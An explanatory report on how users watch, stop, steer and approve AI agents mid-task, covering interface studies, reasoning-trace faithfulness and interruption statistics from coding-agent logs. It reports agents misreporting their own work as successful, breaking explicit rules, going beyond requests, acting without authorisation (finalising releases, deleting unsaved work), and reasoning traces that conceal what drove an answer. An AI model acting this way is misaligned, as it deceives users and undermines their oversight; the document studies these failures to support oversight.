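# Monitoring and redirecting AI agents while they are still working

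## What does it mean to intervene while an agent is still working?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly reasoning, using tools and reading the results. The tools might be a web browser, an email account, a calendar or a computer's command line, so an agent can change things outside the conversation. People use agents to repair software, fill in web forms and search through research papers. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prototype interface from Microsoft Research, puts the length of such tasks at a few minutes to a few hours. For much of that time, the user can see at least part of what the agent is doing. Intervening means acting on what they see before the agent has finished, for example by stopping it, correcting it, refusing it permission for something or doing part of the job by hand.

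### Tokens, steps and turns

A language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a small chunk of text, often a word or part of a word. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the user's request and the tokens the model has just produced. Because the text comes out in order, an application can show it as the model generates it, which is called streaming. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives this as the reason so many applications stream. But the user may not see everything the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Codex streams a summary of that reasoning while the full version travels in encrypted form.

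A model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called a harness, to act. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (Bolin's example is a command that lists the files in a folder), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model has seen so far, and queries the model again. A request therefore changes nothing in the world until the harness carries it out. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool request, at which point the harness returns control to the user.

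A step is one pass through this loop, usually some reasoning followed by one tool call and its result. A turn is everything from the user's message to the moment the agent hands control back, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's developer guide, *How the agent loop works*, instead calls each round trip between model and tools a turn. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests, and the agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports success. The guide counts this as four turns, but by Bolin's definition it is one turn with four steps.

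A step boundary is the point after the last tool has returned its result and before the model starts the next step. The user can add a new message at that point without interrupting an action.

### A dinner that should have been outdoors

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise an indoor dinner for their team. Just after the agent sends out a proposal, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue instead. The fictional run below adapts this scenario from *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which used it to test agents.

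| Time | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The user asks for an indoor team dinner next week | A request |
| 0:10 | Step 1: the agent reads the team's calendars and finds Thursday evening free | Information in the conversation |
| 0:40 | Step 2: the agent drafts an invitation to an indoor dinner on Thursday, place to follow | A draft that the agent can delete |
| 1:10 | Step 3: the agent emails the invitation, which reaches the team within seconds | Emails that nobody can unsend |
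| 1:15 | The user, reading along, realises that the event should be outdoors | |
| 1:30 | The email tool confirms delivery, and step 3 ends | A step boundary |
| 1:45 | Step 4: the agent books a restaurant table | A reservation that someone would have to cancel |
| 2:05 | The agent reports that the dinner is arranged | The end of the turn |

The agent has followed the request exactly, but the request was wrong. At 1:15 the agent has sent the email, and the user has half a minute before it makes the booking.

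### What the user can do, and what happens to the work already done

The bluntest option is a stop, which ends the turn. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for its next instruction, according to *How Claude Code works*. A stop at 1:15 would prevent an unwanted reservation, but the Thursday date and the draft would remain, and cancelling the email tool would not recall messages already sent. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code*, the manual for the chat panel in its code editor, also warns that stopping a request does not undo file edits, terminal commands or anything else the agent has completed.

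Steering means sending a correction that the agent takes into account during the current turn. OpenAI's introductory guide *Working with Codex* describes an everyday case in which someone tells the agent to remove a paragraph when they meant to ask for a rewrite, then types the correction while the agent is working. In the dinner run, if the user sent "make it outdoors" at 1:20, the message would wait ten seconds and then enter the conversation at the step boundary as another user message. The agent could still use the free Thursday, write to the team again and look for a park with barbecues, and it would never contact the restaurant.

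Twenty seconds later, the same message would probably do less good. By 1:40 the model may already have requested the booking. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* explains that in its toolkit for building agents, a correction sent at that point takes effect only after the call completes. The agent would book the indoor table, read the correction and have to cancel. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a developer guide to a similar function, adds that steering neither undoes earlier actions nor cancels tools that have already started. In OpenAI's system, "accepted" means that a steering message is queued, not that the model has acted on it.

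A user can also queue a message, which then starts a new turn once the current one is over. This would be a poor way to correct the dinner, because the agent would book the restaurant and report success before reading the message about the outdoors. Queueing suits additions, such as a request to ask everyone about allergies afterwards. GitHub recommends queueing for most messages, because it does not disturb work in progress, and steering when the agent is doing the wrong thing. The two can look identical on the screen, since in both the user types a line of text while the agent is busy. GitHub's toolkit queues by default, while VS Code steers.

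With an approval, the agent or its harness chooses when to pause before an action so the user can permit or refuse it. Had the email needed approval, the user would have been shown the word "indoor" at 1:10, before anything was sent, and a refusal would have meant only a redraft, though they might also have approved it without reading it. After a refusal in Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Asking about every action would be tiresome, so products ask only about some. OpenAI designed the cloud browser in ChatGPT, which operates public websites for the user, to ask before actions that are hard to undo or that commit the user financially or legally. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises people to check the recipient, the date and any price before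 they agree.

Some agents write out a plan first, and the user can edit it. Mozannar and colleagues' interface shows the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user rewrites the steps directly or asks for changes by message, and the agent does nothing until the user accepts the plan. In their example, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the right one, and a small edit prevents a wasted search. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, one of its models can show a plan at the start of an answer for a similar reason, so that the user can adjust course while the model is still working. In the dinner example, the user could have corrected the plan before step 1 by changing one word. At 1:15, an edit can change only the remaining steps, and deleting "email the invitation" from the list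 would not recall an email already sent.

Finally, the user can take over part of the work. In another example from Mozannar and colleagues, an agent is booking a shuttle to work when the employee interrupts, picks a different seat in the agent's browser window and hands control back. The organiser of the dinner could also reserve a picnic ground themselves. The agent would then have to find out, or it might book the restaurant anyway. *CowPilot* (2025), a system for sharing web tasks between a person and an agent, tracks what the user does on the page after rejecting or pausing one of the agent's actions. It translates those clicks and entries into the same set of actions that the agent uses, and includes them in the model's input when the user resumes the agent and the model chooses its next action.

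In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers work beside an agent on a shared canvas in the design program Figma. Without such a record, the agent could not tell the designers' changes from its own. It sometimes misread or reversed their edits, and the designers became reluctant to step in, although watching the agent had shown them many places where they wanted to.

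### Transaction or stream

Zhai and colleagues sort these possibilities into two models of interaction. In the first, a run is a transaction. The user hands over a request and has no further say until the agent succeeds or fails. Someone who changes their mind at 1:15 can either wait for a result they know is wrong or interrupt and lose the progress so far. Much research on language models has made a similar assumption. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "frozen world" assumption, meaning that researchers give a model a fixed problem and nothing about the problem changes while the model computes. According to the paper, the standard remedy when something does change is to abort, edit the text by hand and start again, which throws away useful partial work. Restarting the dinner task would mean reading the calendars again, which takes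 little work, but the agent might also send the team a second invitation because it would have no record of the first.

The alternative is to treat execution as a stream, in which the agent and the user act at the same time over a channel that stays open in both directions. Zhai and colleagues define the stream as a sequence of events ordered by time, each of one of four kinds:

- a thought, meaning reasoning that the agent writes
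- an action that the agent takes
- an observation that comes back from the outside world
- an injection, their word for a revision from the user

The agent's own loop generates its thoughts, actions and observations, while injections come from outside the loop at times the agent can't predict. A transactional agent gets its whole specification at the start, so it can't take in anything the user realises while it is working.

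Zhai and colleagues overstate their case when they attribute the transactional assumption to "all current agent architectures". In July 2025, OpenAI was already promising in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users could interrupt without losing previous progress. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that delivers new messages before the model's next step, and compares this feature with related controls for Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

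Such products are closer to the stream model than the two names suggest. The user can type at any time, and the agent reads the message at the next opportunity. Zhai and colleagues' software works in much the same way, checking for new messages after each event. But their algorithm then looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the revision and cannot simply be reversed, and returns the agent to the point just before it. It compensates for the damage where it can, for example by sending a correction after an email, and plans again from there. Ordinary steering adds the user's message to the conversation and leaves any repair to the model. How much either approach can repair depends on how reversible the agent's actions were.

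Some evidence suggests that people will work alongside an agent if the software can handle both working at once. After their first study, Son and colleagues built a second agent that tracks the user's edits and decides whether each one should change its plan or counts as the user's separate work. Twelve designers used it over two days and worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of the 255 turns. Some finished subtasks that the agent had not reached yet, while others copied a half-finished design and developed it on their own. The group was small and the software was made for this purpose. Designer and agent could also both change the work on a canvas as it took shape, a shared surface that an agent sending email does not offer.

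The dinner raises three questions for anyone designing the interface. The first is when the user should step in. A correction at 1:05 only changes a draft, at 1:15 it requires a second email, and at 2:10 it also requires cancelling the reservation, yet a user who checks every step has delegated very little. The second is how much work the interruption discards, how much of the user's attention it takes, and how much it confuses the people who received the first invitation. The third is how to change the plan partway, so that the agent keeps the Thursday date and drops the restaurant.

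## What can a user see while an agent works, and does watching help?

The user in the dinner example noticed the mistake at 1:15 because they were reading along. Agent interfaces show several things a user can read, and each helps the user catch a different kind of mistake.

| Display | What appears | A mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, in full or as a summary | Text the model writes before it acts | An assumption that the team wants to eat indoors |
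| Tool calls and results | Each command, search or message, with what came back | An email to the wrong team |
| Changed files | The lines that the agent added or removed | An edit to a file that nobody mentioned |
| Task list | Steps finished and steps to come | A restaurant booking that the agent has yet to make |
| Live browser view | The page the agent is using and what it enters there | The wrong date in a reservation form |

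Reasoning and task lists appear before the agent acts, when mistakes are still easy to correct. But the model writes them, and the agent may then do something else. A log of tool calls or changed files is more reliable evidence of what the agent did, because the harness can record what it actually ran, but the action has usually started or finished by the time its entry appears.

How much a user sees also depends on the product and the kind of work. In Google's Antigravity 2.0, people building a web application can follow a live reasoning trace and watch the code as it is written. In Google's AI Studio, people generating a video see little more than a spinner until the clip arrives. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, observed people using both, and those making videos were much more likely to switch to other tasks.

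### How much reasoning do products show?

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 showed users only a summary of its reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released its R1 model, which showed the full text of its reasoning. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), OpenAI responded by showing more detail in o3-mini, partly because users had complained that they couldn't debug their prompts.

As of May 2026, ChatGPT, like Codex, still showed users a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full text, typically in a drop-down that they could choose to open. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested full reasoning traces with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, because GPT-5 supplied only a summary.

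### Does the visible reasoning reflect what drives the answer?

Even a full trace may leave out something that influenced the model. In the 2026 paper *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers inserted short hints into the reasoning of three models, which then processed the hints as if they had written them. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the models' answers, so the written reasoning does affect the output. But when asked directly, the models systematically failed to acknowledge the hints' influence.

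The paper also cites earlier findings of the same kind. Some models gave biased answers or corrected their own errors without mentioning it in their traces. Others wrote harmless-looking reasoning while doing something harmful.

This means a user learns more from a visible mistake in the agent's reasoning than from reasoning that looks fine. If the agent wrongly writes that it needs an indoor venue, the user should correct it, since that text is likely to shape what the agent does next. The user still has to check who will receive an email before the agent sends it, even when the reasoning looks fine.

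### Do people judge better when they can read the reasoning?

Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily, including software engineers, designers and researchers. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But participants mostly described the traces as illegible, and watching often felt like a waste of time. One participant could not evaluate what the agent was doing and had settled for "I basically trust it".

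Fernandes and colleagues tested whether reading a model's reasoning improves people's judgement. They gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions, with an AI chat to help. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw each answer with a short summary of the reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the models got exactly half right, which meant anyone who copied the AI would score about 5 out of 10.

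| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summaries raised trust without improving performance. People who saw the full traces did worse than the other groups, but thought they had done just as well. When asked how they had used the AI, about a third of them said they accepted its answers with little checking. Only a fifth had worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning. One in ten found the trace a burden, and some had asked the model to shorten it.

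The length of the traces may not fully explain the drop in performance. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Both models got the same number of problems right, but they may have made different errors or written in a different style. The comparison between summaries and bare answers doesn't have this problem, because both groups used GPT-5.

The layout of the reasoning matters too, and people don't necessarily prefer the layout that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They planted one mistake in each of 42 otherwise correct traces and asked 50 people to judge a mix of flawed and correct traces. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at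 finding mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms on correct traces, and they showed high trust but were little inclined to check.

R1's raw reasoning is harder to read than the tidy steps in that experiment. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of the kinds they compared. They judged summaries of those traces to be more faithful, even though a summary is further removed from what the model wrote.

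Users can trust an AI more for reasons that have little to do with whether its answer is right. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking facts with AI advice. Correct explanations and expressions of certainty both made participants more likely to take the advice. The way the interface presented the explanation made no significant difference.

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) provides an even clearer case. In the study, 234 people described personal problems to a chatbot. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice appeared. The panel contained only a statement of the chatbot's aims, which stressed either emotional support or expertise, so it couldn't help anyone check the advice. The instructions for producing the advice were identical in all three groups. Yet people who saw the expertise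 version rated the chatbot 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 among people who saw no panel. The emotional version made the chatbot seem warmer.

In these experiments, people judged answers or advice rather than supervising an agent halfway through a job. An agent's user can often check more directly, by opening a file or reading a draft email. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that traces might be more useful where such a check takes one click, but they did not test this.

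### WaitGPT: a diagram that grows with the code

One alternative is to replace what the model writes with something easier to follow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried this for data analysis in *WaitGPT*. They first interviewed eight people who used ChatGPT to analyse data. ChatGPT hid its code by default and showed progress as a percentage, and seven of the eight hardly ever opened the code while the model was writing it. Most turned to something else, then inspected the script once it was done. By then, a small early error could have spoiled everything after it.

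As the model writes its code, WaitGPT turns the code into a diagram. An ordinary program, not another language model, picks out operations such as loading, filtering, sorting and merging tables. Each operation becomes a box that shows its main settings, with lines to the tables it uses. The system also runs the code piece by piece, and small grids move along the lines to show how the number of rows and columns changes.

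Xie and colleagues describe a lecturer who asks the system to combine a table of student profiles with a table of assignment scores. She sees the row count shrink at the merge, which means some students have dropped out of the data. She changes the setting in the merge box to match the tables by student ID and reruns the code. She doesn't have to explain the problem in a new message or wait for the model to rewrite the whole analysis. Users can also select a box and ask the model about that operation alone.

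Twelve postgraduate students tested the system on ten set tasks, deciding whether the model's code was correct in each. Each student did half the tasks with the diagram and half with ordinary code and comments, so six people tried each task each way. On the six tasks that contained a mistake, participants succeeded in total 24 times out of 36 with the diagram and 21 times out of 36 without it.

The whole difference came from one task, in which the code had sorted values stored as text. Five of six people got it right with the diagram, compared with two of six without it. Being able to open the table straight away helped those with the diagram. On the other five faulty tasks, people got 19 out of 30 right both with and without the diagram. The diagram halved the average time on the sorting task, but on another task people took over a minute longer with it. Ten of the 12 participants still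 said it made them more confident in the results, and they found it less mentally demanding than reading code.

The diagram did worse than the code on only one task, a request for the ten highest-paid current employees. The model's code didn't exclude people on leave. Four of six participants succeeded with the diagram, compared with five of six using the code. A difference of one person proves little, but the diagram can hide a missing operation because it has boxes only for the operations the code performs. One participant also asked what would happen if the model made an error in a setting that the diagram didn't display. For example, the diagram labelled a custom function as a function without showing what it did.

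Several later systems develop the same idea. Bai, Huang and Li built BobFlow, in which a person and an agent work on a diagram of the data's path instead of a script. *AdaLens* (2026) presents long-running analyses as an interactive storyline. Pu and colleagues also point to AGDebugger, for inspecting and steering teams of agents, and AgentGUI, for observing long runs. They argue that such tools are generally designed for users who have the time and motivation to inspect the work deliberately, whereas many waits last only a minute or two.

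### Sidecar: picking out the agent's decisions

Pu and colleagues designed Sidecar for those short waits. Their interviewees had little to do while waiting except read a trace they couldn't follow, but if they left, they lost track of the task. Seven admitted to ending up on their phones or social media. The interviewees wanted help they could ignore, without pop-ups.

Sidecar is a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's own. It gathers the conversation, the live reasoning, the code and any images or previews. A fast language model reads this material and posts short notes below the chat. Some notes describe decisions the agent made that the user's prompt had left open. Others suggest directions to explore. Clicking a note opens a card with the evidence behind it, such as the relevant lines of code.

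In Pu and colleagues' example, a product manager asks an agent to build a web tool for organising potluck dinners. While the agent works, Sidecar shows a note that the agent has chosen a formula for how many dishes a party needs. The manager opens the note and considers changing the formula to allow for guests with bigger appetites. She can discuss the idea with Sidecar and draft her next message there, but the agent receives nothing until she sends the message. Several participants in the later study liked this separation because they could think aloud without the agent starting to act on a half-formed idea.

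That study had 16 participants, all from a large technology company. Half built small web tools and half made sets of short videos. Everyone did one task with Sidecar and another with the agent's normal interface, for about 15 minutes each. In total, participants waited for the agent 119 times, typically for a little over a minute.

| | Normal interface | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
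| Waits during which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented, out of 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Feeling involved in what the AI was doing, out of 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The ratings are medians. The tab figures don't include time that people spent on their phones or in programs outside the browser.

The notes helped some people intervene. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them, who was building a game, realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was making and stepped in. With the normal interface, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. Another participant interrupted a run because a note showed that it had departed from the prompt. Participants also noticed gaps in their own instructions that they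 might otherwise have found only in the result.

But the extra thinking was tiring. People had to interpret each note and relate it to the agent's work, which was harder when the note was about something too far ahead. One participant was still following up one suggestion when the next appeared, and described a loop of "thinking ahead on the step that you're thinking ahead on". A designer with no coding background received notes about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where the agent got the spacing and the font.

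The study had 16 people from one company work on assigned tasks for half an hour, so it can't show whether the benefits last. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. The comparison condition had no side panel, so a second chat without notes about decisions might have kept people on the page just as well. Pu and colleagues logged where people spent their time and which notes they opened, but they did not count how many of the agent's errors people found, or how many Sidecar missed, so the study can't show whether staying on the page helped people catch mistakes.

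### Should an interface show everything or only the decisions?

The main argument for showing everything is that nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. Developers debugging a prompt may need details that would not interest anyone else. Lim and colleagues' results also favour plain reasoning over more elaborate formats, at least when the reasoning is a few steps long. But an agent's trace can be far longer, and users may not read it. Pu and colleagues' interviewees used agents every day and still could not follow their traces.

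A list of decisions requires less reading, and it directs attention to the choices where the user may know something that the agent doesn't. In the dinner example, the list might show that the agent has picked Thursday and plans to invite the whole team. It would probably leave out "indoors", because the user had specified that. The mistake was in the request itself, so a display that covers only the choices the user left open would not reveal it. A suggestion to consider an outdoor venue might have helped, but only if it appeared before the agent sent the email.

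The more general objection is that a summary can leave out the error. WaitGPT's diagram omits details fairly predictably, because its program always looks for the same operations. A language model that chooses which decisions to show could overlook almost anything. If it works from another model's reasoning, it can also miss whatever that reasoning leaves out. Sidecar reduces this second problem by drawing on code and finished output, where an unwanted choice may be visible even if the agent never wrote about it.

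Sidecar's links to the evidence are another partial remedy, but they help only when people use them. Participants opened 40% of the notes, and many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. Good notes could therefore make people less likely to notice problems the notes omit.

On this evidence, a sensible default is a short list of decisions, each linked to the action or line of code behind it, with a complete log available. People who are debugging can click through to the full reasoning. Before the agent does something that is hard to undo, the user should see exactly what it will do. For an email, that means the actual message and its recipients, because a summary could leave out the word that is wrong.

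## How often do people interrupt agents, and why?

Programmers stop their coding agents in roughly one turn out of twenty. They correct the agent far more often after the turn ends, by telling it that the result is broken or not what they meant. These figures come from logs of real sessions and vary considerably depending on what the researchers counted.

### Do people interrupt more as they gain experience?

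In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Miles McCain and colleagues analysed interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. More experienced users also made more use of full auto-approval, which lets the agent take any action without permission. Its use rose from about 20% of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

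As people gain experience, they both trust the agent more and interrupt it more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise it. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A beginner organising the team dinner would catch the indoor invitation when the agent asked permission to send it, whereas an experienced user would have to notice it in the log and press Escape.

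The news site The Decoder was less enthusiastic in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The logs don't show whether they were watching during those turns.

Harder tasks could also explain the rise. Anthropic acknowledges this, and in its own data people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a second study covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the estimated value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It also found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. Longer turns give users more chances to interrupt. Interrupting 5% of five-action turns means one interruption per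 100 actions, and interrupting 9% of 12-action turns means slightly less than one. If experienced users' turns are longer in the same proportion, they don't interrupt more often per action. This is only an illustration, because the second study rated how well people knew the task, not how long they had used Claude Code.

People who reach 750 sessions within months of signing up are unusually heavy users, and they may have interrupted more from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People don't always intervene more as they become familiar with an agent, at least when the agent is improving too.

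Part of the growth in auto-approval may also reflect people discovering the setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default. Others may have stopped reading the requests long before they turned them off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey of software practitioners, a third of the 107 people who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about such requests over time. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust.

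*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that those who granted agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and used no more safeguards than others. The survey did not test whether they interrupted agents more, so it doesn't rule out Anthropic's reading that experienced users replace approval with closer watching. But it makes it harder to accept that people who give agents more freedom take more care elsewhere.

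The product has also changed since the February figures. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", where an automated check replaces most requests for approval. Many newcomers now start with the kind of autonomy that users previously adopted as they gained experience. The February figures don't show whether these newcomers also interrupt agents the way experienced users do.

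### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

The other large source, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), is public and contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 open-source projects. The sessions come from 589 people who had installed Entire, a tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The overall rates of interruption, pushback and clarifying questions cover only that part, so that they can be compared with Anthropic's.

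Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In one case, a user had asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead of editing the file. The user stopped it and sent the original request again, word for word.

The rate stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026, even though people were handing over much more of the work. Agents wrote virtually all of the committed code in under 20% of sessions in February and in more than half by late summer. The rate is close to that of Anthropic's new users, although people who install a new tool for logging their agents are unlikely to be beginners.

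Many interruptions came just as the agent was about to start work. In Claude Code, the agent makes a particular tool call when it has finished planning and is ready to start. This call accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls in the dataset, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often redirect the agent before it changes any code. Some of these cases may be closer to a refusal than an interruption, since Claude Code presents its plan for approval at that point. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

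Pushback was about ten times as common as interruption. It followed 45.7% of turns, and the two together account for 50.2%. Baumann and colleagues count three kinds of message as pushback:

- a correction, such as pointing out that the agent changed the wrong file
- a rejection, such as telling it to undo the last change
- a failure report, such as saying that the program still crashes

The definition of a correction includes a change of mind, such as a user deciding to skip the tests after all, so this pushback does not mean that the agent was wrong half the time. Some work also naturally involves adjusting things along the way. The pushback rate reached 74% in a group of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps.

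The count also depends on a small language model that labelled each message after reading the conversation before it. Its instructions favoured pushback in uncertain cases if the message contained words such as "wrong" or "broken". The model matched the human answer on whether a message was pushback at all for 79 of 100 test messages. Two people labelling separately agreed on 94% of the messages they labelled. The true figure could therefore differ noticeably from 45.7%, though probably not by enough to make pushback rarer than interruption.

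These numbers may also include a third kind of intervention, the steering message, which a user types while the agent keeps working. The logs mark where a user interrupted a request, but a steering message need not stop anything and may look like any other prompt in the record. SWE-chat's 4.5% is therefore best read as a rate of stops, and some steering may have been counted as pushback.

### What are people correcting?

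Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 14% had little to do with a fault. Half of these users had received enough help to continue alone, and the other half wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the program. In only 5% of cases, users were changing their requirements partway through.

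The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons, though the survey asked which reasons applied, not how often each occurred. The most common, selected by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Just over half interrupted because of a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and about as many because the agent had changed more than they asked. Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. People seem to interrupt mostly to keep the work on course, and less often to prevent an accident.

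*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. It covers 20,574 sessions with agents built into a code editor or run from the command line. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

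A language model searched each session for breakdowns that led the developer to correct the agent or push back. A second pass discarded almost half the candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. The table shows the seven forms these episodes took. An episode can have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Tang and colleagues did not record when the user could first have noticed each problem, so the last column is an inference from their definitions.

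| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example | When it would tend to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38% | Turned a small change to one database column into a full migration | During the turn |
| Misread the request | 27% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | During the turn, to someone reading closely |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Announced a successful upload that had failed | After the turn |
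| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that used to work | When someone runs the program |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed stored temporary files for an error in one particular file | During the turn, to someone who knows the project |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Treated a question about the code as permission to change it | During the turn |
| Botched a command | 3% | Used the wrong file path | At once, from the error message |

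The README case would fit the second-to-last row, or perhaps the second. The user didn't need to understand the agent's reasoning, because an installation command is clearly not an edit to a text file.

About 90% of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but damaged nothing. Another 8% did damage that was easy to reverse, typically by breaking code that someone had to repair before continuing. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In most of those, an agent did something without the required authorisation, such as finalising a release or deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

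Agents on the command line broke explicit rules more often than those in editors, in 49% of episodes compared with 32%. Any damage they did was also more likely to reach beyond the code to the wider project or an outside service. But the two groups used different products for different tasks, so the setting may not explain these differences.

Tang and colleagues could see how the problem ended in only 9% of episodes. In those 1,504 cases, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91%, the developer took over in about 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The 91% is high partly because the researchers only looked for problems that had provoked a correction. An agent that fixed a mistake before anyone complained would usually not appear in the data, so the 3% is not a measure of how often agents notice their own errors. Even in this sample, agents corrected on their own a fifth of the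 botched commands whose outcome was visible, probably because the commands produced error messages.

Tang and colleagues also found far fewer problems per message than SWE-chat's pushback rate of almost one in two would suggest. In command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, they counted about one episode for every 20 user messages. They kept only well-supported cases and could treat several complaints about the same fault as one episode. A change of mind would not count unless the agent had also departed from what the user asked or meant. The gap gives some idea of how much these rates depend on the definition.

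### Why does most correction come after the turn?

One reason people don't interrupt agents more is that they often don't have time. Half of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat ended within about 20 seconds, and 90% within a minute and a half. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only one SWE-chat turn in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

Many faults also can't be seen until the agent has finished. Watching helps when an agent installs software instead of editing a file. It helps much less when the agent writes plausible code that crashes on first use, or reports in its final message that a failed test passed. Such false reports made up a growing share of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied between February 2025 and April 2026, though the overall rate of problems per message fell.

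The 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored an agent as it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They put their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. The researchers suspect this was workable because the developers divided large jobs into small pieces, so each run was short and its result easy to check. Two developers also found it inefficient or unreliable to correct an agent midway. One said that redirecting it did not get it back on track, so it was better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

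Respondents to larger surveys from 2026 described more active supervision. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary, 52% checked the result at the end, and 40% let the agent run with little monitoring. They could choose more than one answer. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. These answers are compatible with an interruption rate of 4.5%, because someone who stops the agent once in 50 turns can truthfully say that they interrupt it when necessary.

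Running several agents at once makes it even harder to step in on time. People interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026), a system for supervising parallel coding sessions, clicked through windows looking for a spinner that had stopped. They sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question nobody had seen.

### How often does the agent stop to ask?

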